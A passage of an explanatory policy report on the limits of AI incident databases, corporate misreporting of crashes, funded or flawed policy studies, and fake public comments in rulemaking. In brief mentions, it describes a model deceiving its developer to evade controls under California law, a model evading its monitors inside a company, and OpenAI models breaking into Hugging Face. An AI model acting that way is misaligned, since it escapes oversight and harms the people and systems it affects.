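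The third record, MIT's AI Incident Tracker, collects no incidents of its own. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* explains that a language model labels 1,600 entries from the AI Incident Database by cause, type of risk and severity. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) reports a test of this labelling on ten incidents. Two experts' ratings of how severe the harms were had an agreement score of only 0.31, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The best model matched the experts on every measure, but only after the team had rewritten its instructions using the same ten incidents. A chart of "severe" AI incidents therefore depends on a judgement on which experts often disagree.

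The OECD's total is more than ten times the AI Incident Database's, partly because the OECD also counts hazards. Of its 17 newest entries on 3 December, nine were hazards, and seven of those recorded somebody's warning. One reported Elon Musk saying that AI could lead to human extinction, and another reported the Greek prime minister warning students about deepfakes. The OECD defines a hazard as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system could plausibly lead to harm, and an interview hardly fits that definition. Because the OECD counts such warnings anyway, anyone the press quotes can raise its total by voicing concern about AI.

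### What news coverage does to a trend

The AI Incident Database recorded fewer than 100 incidents a year until 2022 and 362 in 2025, according to Stanford's AI Index, as cited by Globaia. Daniel Atherton, an editor at the database, told TIME that the rise partly reflects closer media scrutiny (Booth, 2026, *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*).

A database's count is the number of incidents multiplied by the share that get recorded. If 1,000 incidents happened every year and growing press interest raised that share from 10% to 36%, the count would climb from 100 to 360 with no change in harm. The count can also understate growth in harm, for example if deepfake scams multiply while reporters lose interest in them because they have become ordinary.

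The OECD partly corrects for growth in AI news by showing incidents and hazards as a percentage of all AI events in the news, and notes that this percentage has fallen. But the percentage also depends on how much other AI news there is. If incidents doubled while coverage of product launches and share prices tripled the total volume of AI news, the percentage would fall by a third. A campaigner could accurately quote the rising total and a company the falling percentage from the same page.

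Editors' choices also affect incident counts. Between May and July 2026 the AI Incident Database added 148 incidents, and Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, warned readers not to treat the clusters among them as measures of frequency. He had noticed reports of manipulated media around an election in Kosovo and searched back through the local press. As a result, 14 of the 25 new entries on political manipulation concern Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people. Kosovo may have no more political manipulation than its neighbours, where nobody has searched as thoroughly. The two previous quarterly batches held 109 and 108 incidents, so one editor's research could account for much of the increase.

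Harm that nobody reports does not appear in the database. Someone who loses a job because of a faulty automated score may never learn that software was involved. The source of a publicly known harm may also be unknown. Booth reports that more than a third of the database's incidents since 2023 involved an unknown AI developer, often because victims of a scam know which social network carried it but not which tool made it.

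### Estimating what is missing

Ecologists estimate the size of a fish population, including the fish they never see, by tagging and releasing some fish and checking how many of them turn up in a second catch. This method, called capture-recapture, also works with lists.

Suppose one database lists 300 incidents, another lists 200, and 60 appear in both. The first database has caught 60 of the second's 200, or 30%. If it has caught 30% of all incidents too, the total is 300 / 0.3 = 1,000. In general,

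estimated total = (size of list 1 × size of list 2) / number in both

The two lists contain 440 different incidents, so the estimated total of 1,000 implies that 560 are missing from both. Because the size of the overlap depends partly on chance, the total could be roughly 800 to 1,200.

The method assumes that being on one list makes an incident no more likely to be on the other. Databases that draw on the same news break this assumption. If 2,000 incidents happened and the press covered half of them, a database that finds 30% of the covered incidents will list 300, and one that finds 20% will list 200. About 60 will be in both, and the formula gives 1,000 again. That is an estimate of how many incidents reached the news, and the other 1,000 have no effect on it.

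Even among covered incidents, both databases are more likely to include the famous ones. Suppose 200 of 1,000 incidents made headlines and 800 got a paragraph in a local paper. The first database includes 70% of the famous incidents and 20% of the obscure ones, and the second includes 50% and 12.5%. Their lists still hold 300 and 200 incidents, but the expected overlap rises to 90, and the estimate falls to 667. In the extreme case, comparing the AI Incident Database with the MIT tracker, which copies it, the formula would produce an estimate with hardly any missing incidents.

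A better second list would come from a source other than the news, such as hospital records, insurance claims or court files. Matching errors can also distort the estimate. If an analyst missed 12 of the 60 shared incidents because the databases described them differently, the estimate would rise from 1,000 to 1,250.

### What companies leave out

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car ran over her and stopped. Its sensors did not detect that she was underneath, so it tried to pull over and dragged her more than 20 feet.

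Cruise had to report the crash to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, Cruise employees described the crash in a video call the following morning without mentioning the dragging. They tried to show a video of the crash, but the part with the dragging didn't play. That afternoon the company filed a written report that also left out the dragging. Cruise gave NHTSA the full video the same day but did not correct its account in a second report ten days after the crash.

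The omission removed the part of the crash for which the software was most clearly to blame. An analyst who read only the report would have learned that another driver caused the collision and that the Cruise car stopped. In November 2024 Cruise admitted providing a false record with intent to influence the investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. Prosecutors deferred the charge for three years on condition that the company set up a safety compliance programme. The business consequences were far worse than the fine. California suspended the company's driverless permits within weeks of the crash, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024.

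Late reports can distort a record as well. Since 2021 NHTSA has required carmakers to report certain crashes involving driver-assistance systems, which steer and brake while the driver stays responsible. In August 2025 it opened an inquiry into Tesla reports that had arrived several months or more after the crashes. The rules generally required reports within one or five days of the company learning of a crash. Claims Journal (2025) reported that Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection and said the fault had been fixed.

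In its follow-up letter, *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), NHTSA lists about 120 late reports and asks Tesla when it first learned of each crash. NHTSA also asks about crashes that customers had described in complaints or warranty claims and that Tesla might never have reported. The letter does not accuse Tesla of concealment, and a data fault is a believable explanation for the late reports. Still, anyone studying recent crashes during the delay would have seen too few. A deadline that starts when a company learns of a crash also favours companies that are slow to find out.

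### Blacked-out narratives

*Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla accounts for about 85% of the industry's driver-assistance crash reports, nearly 4,000 crashes, and has blacked out the description of the crash in 99.9% of them. GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota black out almost none. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on SGO Extension* (2026) explains that companies may legally claim confidentiality for the crash description, the software version, and whether the car was somewhere the system was designed to work. Consumer Reports accepts that trade secrets may need protection but objects to hiding what happened on a public road.

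NHTSA can read the full text, so the redactions hide information only from outsiders, but outsiders might notice what the regulator misses. Cruise's false statement was in the narrative field. If the company had redacted that field, no journalist or victim's lawyer could have compared the statement with the video.

Lambert's team gets around some of the redactions by matching the remaining fields, such as the city, month, vehicle and time of the crash, with police accounts in the local press. Lambert concedes that Tesla's customers probably drive more miles with driver assistance than any other carmaker's, so a high crash count does not prove that Tesla's system is worse.

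Withholding crash details can also hide evidence in a company's favor. In 2026 Tesla released the narratives of all 17 crashes involving its robotaxis, after months as the only robotaxi operator to redact all of its crash narratives. Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes* concluded that the automated system was not at fault in most of them, though some were concerning. At least two happened while a person was driving the car remotely, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*.

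### Was it the AI?

An event can involve an AI system without the system having caused it, and a company can lower its incident count by defining involvement narrowly. In a June 2026 letter, Senator Markey's office objected that Tesla's own safety statistics count a crash as involving Full Self-Driving only if the system was active within five seconds of impact. NHTSA uses a 30-second window. If a driver takes over in alarm eight seconds before hitting a wall, the crash appears in NHTSA's data but not in Tesla's statistics.

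The wider window will capture some crashes that were entirely the driver's fault. That matters less if the record includes how many seconds passed, because readers can then decide for themselves which crashes to count. Responsibility can also be disputed in chatbot cases. When someone who has talked to a chatbot for months commits a crime, a lawsuit may allege that the chatbot encouraged him, while the company may reply that he would have done it anyway. Most entries in Atherton's list use words such as "allegedly" and "reportedly" for such claims, but a chart of incidents per year drops those words and counts an allegation the same as a proven case.

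### Stories that were never true

In 2023, news outlets around the world reported that an AI-controlled US Air Force drone had killed its human operator in a simulation because he was stopping it from destroying its target. The colonel who told the story then said he had misspoken and was describing a thought experiment. Nobody seems to have intended to deceive, but a frightening, false story reached millions of readers through the kind of respectable outlets that incident databases draw on.

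The OECD's incident monitor is especially vulnerable to false or unverified news stories because its software can create an entry from a single article. In one 2026 case, it classed an account of job losses as an incident while noting that the information was "unverified and anonymous". The AI Incident Database's editors are better placed to stop a crude hoax, but they also depend on the press.

Nobody has publicly documented a deliberate attempt to poison an AI incident database. This is only modestly reassuring, because a well-placed false story would look like any other entry, and the OECD does not verify what it collects.

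Fake entries would also distort a capture-recapture estimate. In the example above, every fake that reached only the second list would add five to the estimated total, so 100 fakes would raise it from 1,000 to 1,500. If all 100 were believed widely enough to reach both lists, the overlap would grow to 160 and the estimate would fall to 750, making the databases look more complete than they are.

### What the law makes AI companies report

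Carmakers have had to report crashes since 2021. Legal duties for the developers of the most advanced AI models are newer and narrower.

| Law | What developers must report | To whom | How fast | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for the most advanced general-purpose models since August 2025 | Serious incidents, including deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and breaches of fundamental rights | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay"; the code of practice sets limits of 2 to 15 days | No routine publication |
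| California's SB 53, since January 2026 | Critical safety incidents | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Anonymised yearly summary, starting in 2027 |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Largely the same incidents as in California | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Yearly report from the office |

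The European code gives developers two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The AI Act separately requires makers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to report incidents, but EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone most of the high-risk rules until at least December 2027.

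California defines a critical safety incident narrowly. The definition covers theft of a model, or loss of control over one, that results in death or injury. It also covers harm from a catastrophe, which the law sets at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. Finally, it covers cases where a model deceives its developer to get around its controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe. If a chatbot encouraged one user's suicide, the developer might have to report it in Europe but not in California. OpenAI's models injured nobody when they broke into Hugging Face, so that incident could qualify only under the last category, and OpenAI would be the first to judge whether it did.

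As Booth notes, only the most serious incidents meet these thresholds. Almost all of the 27 scam and impersonation cases, the largest group in Atherton's summer list, would fall below them. The laws will do little to correct the public databases, but governments may learn from them about dangerous events that no journalist could have seen, such as a model evading its monitors inside a company. Penalties for false statements help only if someone can find the truth, and a regulator would struggle to detect an omission like Cruise's when the event, unlike a crash on a public road, had no outside witness.

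### Pilots and vaccines

In December 1974 a TWA airliner flew into a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

Partly because of that crash, the US aviation regulator and NASA set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others send accounts of mistakes and near misses to NASA, which can't punish them and removes identifying details before adding the reports to a public database. The regulator promises not to use the reports for enforcement unless they concern accidents or crimes. It also generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days, which gives pilots a reason to report their own mistakes.

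The aviation scheme would be harder to copy for AI. Thousands of pilots fly similar aircraft, so a report without names is anonymous. But only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI models, and a useful description of what a model did could identify the company. Reports would often come from employees describing their employer's failures, so a promise from the regulator would not be enough to protect their jobs.

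Anyone can submit a report to VAERS, the US system for vaccine side effects, and the public can read the reports with names removed. This openness makes the system easy to abuse. A doctor named James Laidler once reported that a flu vaccine had turned him into the Incredible Hulk. The system accepted the report, and staff removed it after contacting him and getting his permission. During the Covid-19 pandemic, campaigners presented the deaths recorded in VAERS as caused by the vaccines, although the system records deaths after vaccination whatever the cause.

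VAERS reports have also helped identify real dangers. In 1999, about 15 reports of bowel obstruction in babies led health officials to suspend a new rotavirus vaccine within a year of its approval. Further studies confirmed the risk, and the manufacturer withdrew the vaccine. Officials could act on so few reports because they treat VAERS as a source of suspicions, which they then check against medical records covering millions of people. Those records show how many people had the vaccine and how often unvaccinated people had the same illness.

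The AI databases resemble VAERS without the medical records. A regulator who sees 20 reports of chatbots encouraging self-harm would need to know how many vulnerable people talked to those chatbots and how they would have fared otherwise. The companies have the best information on the first number, but none of the three laws requires them to report it routinely.

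## Commissioned and fabricated studies

A legislator who wants to know what an AI bill will cost, or how many jobs AI will destroy, has to rely on studies, and the people most willing to pay for a study of a bill are usually those who want it to pass or fail. Most of these studies contain no invented data, but they can still mislead her because the analysts have to guess at facts that nobody has measured, and people who quote the results tend to leave out the guesses.

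### How a study reaches a legislator

The client who commissions a study, such as a trade association, a ministry or a campaign group, usually chooses its question. A study of what a law will cost would differ from a study of what harm it will prevent, and few readers of the finished report think about the question the client did not ask.

A client hires a consultancy or think tank, or assigns the study to its own staff. Nobody has data on the effects of a law that has not started, so the analysts assume some of the inputs to a model that estimates those effects in jobs or dollars. The press release leads with the largest number. Journalists repeat it, and a witness quotes it at a hearing, citing the study in a footnote that few legislators will check. A client who dislikes the draft can often decline to publish it, so the public may see only the studies with results the client liked. Weatherall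 and colleagues include this kind of selection in their model as "biased production", and it can occur even when every analyst is honest.

### The funding effect

Sponsored studies tend to reach conclusions that suit the sponsor. Researchers call this the funding effect and have measured it best in medicine. Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero of the University of California found 106 reviews of the health effects of passive smoking, published from 1980 to 1995. Because reviews summarise other people's research, the reviewers had much the same evidence to work from.

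Barnes and Bero compared 106 reviews of the health effects of passive smoking. Of the 31 reviews by people with ties to the tobacco industry, 29 (94%) concluded that passive smoking was harmless, compared with 10 of the other 75 (13%). The tied reviewers were therefore about seven times as likely to reach that conclusion. BMJ's *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions* reported that they were 88 times more likely, but 88 is a ratio of odds. When Barnes and Bero allowed for each review's quality, topic, year and peer review, only the industry tie predicted its conclusion. Three quarters of the reviews did not disclose their funding, so most readers had no reason to be suspicious.

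The effect of sponsorship is smaller in drug trials. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other funding. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that the product worked, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.17 to 1.37. If 60 of every 100 studies with other funding favoured a product, about 76 of every 100 sponsored ones would. The conclusions of sponsored studies also matched their results less often, though only six papers examined this.

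Some of that gap may be innocent, since companies pay for trials of the products they think most promising. But differences in trial quality, as measured by the standard checklists, did not explain the gap. The review is also better evidence of how often sponsors get a favourable result than of how much they exaggerate it. WONCA's *Industry sponsorship influences research outcomes*, a summary for family doctors, notes that 19 papers compared the size of the benefit but reported it too differently for anyone to combine them.

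Sponsors probably have less influence on drug trials than on reviews, because a trial follows a written protocol and regulators may inspect it. Someone writing a review can decide which studies to stress and which to dismiss. An analyst forecasting the cost of an AI law has at least as much freedom as a reviewer, so the passive smoking figures may be the better guide to sponsors' influence on such forecasts.

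Nobody seems to have measured the funding effect in research on AI policy. To repeat Barnes and Bero's analysis, someone would need dozens of studies that answer the same question and would need to know who paid for each. AI policy questions change quickly, and the lenient disclosure norms described in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* leave many of the funders unknown. The evidence for a funding effect in this research is therefore circumstantial. Companies have a strong interest in the results, control much of the data and employ many of the researchers, and studies in other fields have found a funding effect under these conditions.

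### Forty thousand jobs in Colorado

In 2024 Colorado became the first state to pass a broad law, SB 205, on AI in decisions about hiring, loans, housing and similar matters. Companies would have to assess their systems for discrimination, tell people when AI was involved and let them appeal. In August 2025 the governor, Jared Polis, called a special session and asked legislators to reconsider the law before it took effect.

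On 20 August, the day before the first Senate hearing, the Common Sense Institute, a Colorado think tank, published *Unintended Costs* (Young, McKennie and Hereford, 2025). The institute describes itself as non-partisan and a "leading voice for free enterprise". The report's most quoted finding was that the law would leave the state with roughly 40,000 fewer jobs and nearly $7 billion less output in 2030.

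Young and colleagues used REMI, a commercial model of regional economies. The user enters a change, such as higher costs for hospitals, and the software calculates how it spreads through prices, investment and hiring. REMI cannot tell the user how much a law will raise a hospital's costs, so the team had to supply that number. They tried several, which the Common Sense Institute (2025) sets out on its website:

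| What the team assumed | Jobs lost in 2030 |
|---|---|
| Venture capital investment grows 17% less | 328 |
| Venture capital investment grows 39.6% less | 764 |
| Employers spend 10% more on technology for human resources, about $99 million | 1,480 |
| The technology sector adds 40% less to economic growth | 30,359 |
| Production costs rise 1% in six sectors, including health care and finance | about 40,000 |

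The largest estimate is more than 120 times the smallest, and the difference comes almost entirely from the assumptions. Young and colleagues said they assumed a 1% cost increase partly because data were scarce and partly to show that "even a minimal cost burden" could do serious economic damage. They called the figure highly conservative, but they had not surveyed any companies about compliance costs. The result shows what REMI predicts if costs rise by 1%, but it is not evidence that they would rise by that much.

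Judging by the team's own figures, 1% seems like a lot. They calculated that $99 million of extra costs would eliminate 1,480 jobs. At that rate, losing 40,000 jobs would correspond to extra costs of about $2.7 billion a year, though this conversion is rough because a dollar of cost affects jobs differently in different industries. For comparison, the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's most prominent business lobby and an opponent of such laws, has cited a projected cost of over half a billion dollars for a California rule on algorithms. The two measures differ in scope, but Colorado has less than a sixth of California's population.

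The other inputs are not much better supported. The 17% and 39.6% come from a study of venture capital deals in Europe after the General Data Protection Regulation, a privacy law. Young and colleagues first applied 39.6% to venture capital in Colorado and called the result, a loss of 764 jobs, the more likely scenario. They then applied roughly the same percentage to the whole technology sector's contribution to growth, which the European study had not measured, and this multiplied the job losses by 40. For the human resources estimate, they took the 10% from a paper estimating that language models could affect at least 10% of the tasks of most workers. The share of tasks that AI might affect has no obvious connection to the cost of complying with a law.

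The summary also wrongly says that the law could cost Coloradans $8.9 billion in personal income. The body of the study gives $4.1 billion for personal income and $8.9 billion for lost business sales. The study mostly leaves out effects on consumers, so it puts no value on the discrimination that the law was meant to prevent.

To its credit, the institute published enough detail for a reader to find all this. No evidence shows that an AI company ordered the study. InfluenceWatch's *Common Sense Institute* says the institute does not disclose its donors. Using tax filings, Grantable's *Common Sense Institute* found $4.7 million in grants from 38 funders between 2020 and 2025, with the Adolph Coors Foundation giving the most. The institute's belief in free enterprise could explain its choices as well as a client's influence could.

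### How the number travelled

The institute's Kelly Caufield testified at the hearing on 21 August, and the Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB25B-004* (2025) lists her as neutral on the bill, which would have replaced the law that the institute had criticised. Five days later the legislature voted to delay that law until 30 June 2026 (The Colorado Sun, 2025). In May 2026 it passed a weaker replacement. Companies would have to tell consumers when they were using AI for an important decision, but would no longer have to disclose how the AI helped to make it, according to The Colorado Sun's *Colorado’s fierce two-year fight over AI regulation ends with watered-down law* (2026).

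There is no evidence that the study caused either vote. Polis had criticised the law in his signing statement, and technology trade groups had their own witnesses at the hearing.

The figures were also repeated outside Colorado. In November 2025, Crenshaw and Richards (2025) wrote on the US Chamber's website that the institute "projects" the loss of 40,000 jobs, without mentioning the assumed 1% rise in costs. They said it also projects a 1% fall in productivity, which could cost the United States up to 713,000 jobs if it happened nationwide. The institute had told readers that the 1% fall was purely an assumption, taken from a study of Florida by the James Madison Institute (2025), another think tank. The Florida team had described its own assumptions as conservative. Nobody had collected data to support the 1% figure at any stage.

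Crenshaw and Richards also gave a lower national figure of 92,000 jobs, based on a 0.17% slowdown in small businesses' investment in AI. They did not explain where the 0.17% came from. The nearest number in the Colorado study is the 17% for venture capital, so the 0.17% may be a decimal-point error.

By June 2026, the estimate had appeared even without the institute's name. An opinion article in The Colorado Sun, *Colorado’s AI-regulation missteps offer lessons for state and federal lawmakers* (2026), warned that "by one estimate" the law had put 30,000 jobs and $5.5 billion of the state's economy at risk. Those figures come from the scenario in which the technology sector's contribution to growth fell by 40%.

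The same month, Durbin (2026), a senior vice president of the Chamber, told a House subcommittee that 65% of small businesses feared that fragmented regulation would raise their legal and compliance costs. The figure came from the Chamber's own survey. TechInformed's *Fragmented AI and privacy rules may slow small business AI adoption* reports that the survey covered 3,870 firms in June 2025. A random sample of that size would have a margin of error of only about 1.5 percentage points. However, the survey measured worry, and firms can worry about costs that turn out to be small. Legislators should care about that worry, but they can't use the figure to estimate what a law will cost.

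### Asking a chatbot for the figure

Some people on both sides have used AI models to make the estimate. *The Big Tech Oligarchs War Against Workers*, an October 2025 report by the Senate HELP Committee's minority staff, predicted that AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million American jobs in ten years, or about three in five. The staff worked for Senator Bernie Sanders, who favours stronger protection for workers. They gave ChatGPT the federal government's descriptions of occupations and asked it which tasks AI could perform.

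This method has the same weakness as the Colorado study, because its conclusion depends on an input that nobody checked. A chatbot's opinion that AI could do a task is not a measurement, and a job whose tasks AI could do may survive if the AI is expensive or unreliable, or if customers prefer a person. The staff and Axios' *AI could erase 100 million U.S. jobs, Senate Dem report finds* (2025) both said plainly that the staff had asked ChatGPT, but a reader who saw only the headline would have taken the claim for an ordinary finding.

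Will Rinehart, of the free-market American Enterprise Institute, used the technique against regulation. For *How much might AI legislation cost in the U.S.?* (Rinehart, 2025), he told ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to act as compliance officers and estimate how many hours their companies would need to meet two sets of rules. The estimates were much higher than the official ones, and he took this as a sign that officials systematically underestimate costs. He may be right, since an agency that wants to pass a rule has a reason to understate its cost, but the chatbots' estimates may instead be too high. Checking this would require records of how long real companies spent complying.

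In September Rinehart's *The hidden price tag of California's AI oversight bill* (2025) used four language models to estimate that one California bill could cost a firm $2 million to $6 million over a decade. Nine days later Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, another free-market think tank, told a House subcommittee that state AI rules could prove "even more costly and confusing" than Europe's. Thierer (2025) supported the comparison only with a footnote to Rinehart's two articles, and did not mention in the sentence or the footnote that language models had produced the estimates.

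### Studies that fell apart

The MIT paper on AI and scientific discovery, which MIT disowned in May 2025, is a more serious case because the doubts concern its data. According to The Decoder, the paper claimed that when a company with more than 1,000 researchers gave some of its teams an AI tool, those teams produced 44% more new materials, 39% more patents and 17% more new products.

These results were unusually useful to policymakers because there was little other evidence from real laboratories. According to Stanford's timeline, officials quickly cited the paper, which appeared in November 2024. The Congressional Research Service, which briefs members of Congress, cited it in a report on 27 March 2025, and the European Central Bank did so on 1 April. MIT's statement came on 16 May, about seven weeks after the congressional report.

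Official readers had good reason to trust the paper. Futurism reports that the MIT economists David Autor and Daron Acemoglu had praised it, and that Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate, had called it "fantastic". According to *A widely shared AI productivity paper was retracted*, someone who knew computational materials science took the problems to Acemoglu, who alerted MIT. Economists could judge the statistics, but it took a specialist in the laboratory work to see that the account was implausible. MIT has never published its review's findings, citing student privacy, so outsiders know that the university distrusts the data but not exactly why.

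A second withdrawn paper exaggerated the role of AI in ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment. In 2025 researchers at MIT's business school and Safe Security, a company that sells software for managing cyber risks such as ransomware, circulated a working paper claiming that about 80% of these attacks used AI. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont objected that the paper labelled nearly every major criminal group as a user of AI without evidence, and MIT took it offline. Nobody has shown that anyone invented the attacks. The fault seems to have been in how the team decided which ones involved AI.

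Careless use of AI caused a third kind of failure. In 2025 Australia's employment department published a review by the consultancy Deloitte of the computer system that penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations. The department had agreed to pay about A$440,000. Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, found that the report cited works that did not exist and quoted words that a judge had never written. Deloitte issued a corrected version, disclosed that it had used a generative AI model, and agreed to return the last instalment of its fee. The department said that the recommendations still stood. They may have been sound, but readers use a report's references to check whether its claims have support, and some of these claims had none. The draft AI policy that South Africa withdrew in 2026 also cited works that did not exist.

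Calling all of these cases fraud would be unfair. With the Colorado, Senate and ransomware figures, people probably accepted a number too easily because they liked it. A government can dismiss or prosecute a fraudster and reclaim a consultant's fee, but it can hardly punish a think tank for a weak assumption that the think tank openly disclosed.

### What would catch each kind

| Study | What went wrong | What would have exposed it |
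|---|---|---|
| MIT materials paper | Data that the university does not trust | Proof from the company that it had supplied the data |
| 80% of ransomware | AI labels without evidence | A list of the attacks, with the reason for each label |
| 40,000 Colorado jobs | An assumption that others quoted as a finding | The same model run with costs 0.1% higher |
| 100 million US jobs | A chatbot's opinion counted as lost jobs | The same question put to other models, and a comparison with real job losses |
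| Deloitte's review | Invented references | Looking up each reference |

Checking references is the cheapest of these safeguards, and a government department could require it before paying for a report. It would have caught Deloitte's errors, but not the problems with the Colorado study, which mostly cited real research for purposes that research could not support, or with the MIT paper, which was itself the source that others cited.

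Disclosing who funded a study would help readers decide how closely to examine it. University of Sydney's *Pharma funding biases results of drug trials* (2017) reports that Bero, who worked on both the tobacco and the drug reviews, wants the tools for assessing drug studies to take the funder into account. The usual checks on method missed the bias in the drug trials, so the funder's identity carries information that the methods section does not. This weighs against the reasonable objection that a study should be judged by its methods alone, though critics can still use funding as an excuse to ignore an unwelcome result. Disclosure works less well for think tanks. Even a complete list of the Common Sense Institute's donors would not show whether any of them wanted this particular study.

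For forecasts, publishing the assumptions matters more than naming the donors. Analysts could be required to state which input drives the result and to give the result for several values of that input. In Colorado, the analyst would have had to tell legislators that each 0.1% of extra cost would eliminate about 4,000 jobs, if the model responds in proportion, and that nobody knew the true percentage. The hearing could then have turned to what compliance would cost an ordinary hospital or bank, a question that hospital and bank managers could have helped to answer.

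Outside reviewers can test whether the assumptions are realistic. NEPC, an education policy centre at the University of Colorado, reviewed another Common Sense Institute forecast, on the benefits of a tax credit for school scholarships, and pointed out that far fewer people had joined similar programmes than the forecast assumed. But such reviews take weeks, and the institute's witness testified one day after the AI study came out. A legislature could refuse to hear new estimates its own analysts have not had time to read, although in a six-day special session that would exclude nearly all of them.

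Public money could pay for estimates by people with no stake in the answer. They would have to be independent of both industry and the regulator, for the reason behind Rinehart's suspicion of official figures. They should also check their estimates later against what happened. Nobody can check the 40,000-job estimate this way, because Colorado replaced the law before it took effect. The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027. If the state asked a sample of employers to record their compliance costs from that day, the next legislature to consider such a law would have at least one measured number to put into the model.

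## Mass and fake comments in rulemaking

A group that cannot afford a study of a proposed rule can still ask its supporters to write to the agency. A group with more money can hire a firm to find supporters, and some firms have invented them. All the comments go into the same docket, where officials and reporters have no easy way to tell them apart.

### Mass, computer-generated and falsely attributed comments

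A mass comment is one of many identical or nearly identical comments submitted through an organised campaign. The sender may only have clicked a button, but she is a real person who agreed to send it, and federal law does not require her to use her own words.

A computer-generated comment is one that software wrote or submitted. Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI* describes a British service that submits a resident's objection to every housing project under review. The resident does hold the view, though planners may find the objections tiresome.

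A falsely attributed comment is submitted under the name of someone who did not write or approve it, or who does not exist. When news reports call a comment fake, they usually mean this kind.

*Responding to Mass, Computer-Generated, and Malattributed Comments* (2022), a law review article based on a report to a federal advisory body, found no case in which any of these three kinds of comment had violated federal law and concluded that they were not a crisis for rulemaking. The regulation scholar Steve Balla explained one reason in Nextgov/FCW's *Spamming democracy*: agencies mainly look for new information, and the law does not tell them to judge a comment by who sent it. Falsely attributed comments can break state law, however, and New York has collected penalties for them. Balla said people worry most about a combination of the three, in which software sends huge numbers of comments under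 false names.

### Letters against a smoking ban

In April 1994 the U.S. Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) proposed banning smoking at about 6 million job sites. It estimated that secondhand smoke at work caused about 700 cases of lung cancer and up to 13,000 deaths from heart disease a year.

OSHA received more than 100,000 comments on its proposed ban on workplace smoking. According to the Los Angeles Times' *2 1/2 Years Later, OSHA’s Proposed Ban on Workplace Smoking Is Stalled*, cigarette makers organized tens of thousands of them from employees and customers. Many came from members of the National Smokers Alliance, a group funded by the major tobacco firms. Mother Jones' *Secondhand Mail* reported that most of the comments opposed the rule and that the industry had written many of them.

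These mass comments came from real people, so the companies had to solicit them. More than a hundred recipients of these appeals wrote to OSHA in favour of the ban. R.J. Reynolds, the maker of Camel cigarettes, sent one appeal to a woman who had died from smoking eight years earlier. Her daughter responded by asking OSHA to ban cigarettes altogether.

Bryan-Jones and Bero (2003), in *Tobacco industry efforts to defeat the occupational safety and health administration*, used the industry's own documents to identify five strategies, including delaying the rule and recruiting business and labour organisations to oppose it. They judged that all five had worked. OSHA withdrew the proposal in December 2001, explaining in *Indoor Air Quality* (2001) that many states, local governments and employers had restricted smoking in the meantime, and that there was little evidence for the parts of the rule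 unrelated to smoke. Republicans in Congress had also tried to cut the agency's enforcement budget by 40%, so the letters were at most one cause of the rule's failure.

### Thirteen forged letters

In June 2009 the US House of Representatives was about to vote on a climate bill that the coal industry opposed. A coal lobby, the American Coalition for Clean Coal Electricity, was paying a communications firm, the Hawthorn Group, to build opposition to the bill. Hawthorn hired Bonner and Associates, which specialised in producing letters from community groups. Hawthorn named seven Democrats and asked for five letters from each one's district, preferably from groups representing veterans, the elderly or minorities.

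Mother Jones' *Inside Bonner's Climate Letter Forgeries* (2009) reports that the firm gave temporary workers a finished sample letter before anyone had contacted the supposed senders, and paid them a bonus for each letter they obtained. One new worker forged five letters from a local branch of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, within hours of starting. In just over a week he forged 13 of the 58 letters that the firm is known to have sent.

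Some of the other 45 letters may also have misled the lawmakers who read them. The phone scripts included a statement that the callers were working with pensioners or veterans to stop utility bills from doubling, but no disclosure that they worked for the coal industry. A group that signed after such a call may not have known that it was joining a coal industry campaign.

Bonner blamed a rogue employee and fired him. Edward Markey, who chaired the House inquiry, blamed a lack of oversight (House Select Committee on Energy Independence and Global Warming, *Fraudulent Letters Opposing Clean Energy Legislation*, hearing transcript, 2010). I find Markey's explanation more convincing, because a firm that pays by the letter and does not check the letters should expect forgeries. The coal lobby learned of the fraud about two days before the vote, but the three House members who had received the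 letters learned of it only afterward. Two of them voted against the bill, which passed anyway.

The 13 forged letters could influence a lawmaker because of the groups that appeared to have signed them, not because of their number. One congresswoman told the hearing that her office alone had received about 10,000 messages about the bill, so 13 more would hardly have changed the total.

Supporters of climate action also used impersonation that year. The senior Republican on the committee, James Sensenbrenner, described how an activist group called the Yes Men had posed as the US Chamber of Commerce and announced that the Chamber had changed its position on the bill. Reuters and other news organisations ran the story.

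### Eighteen million fakes in one docket

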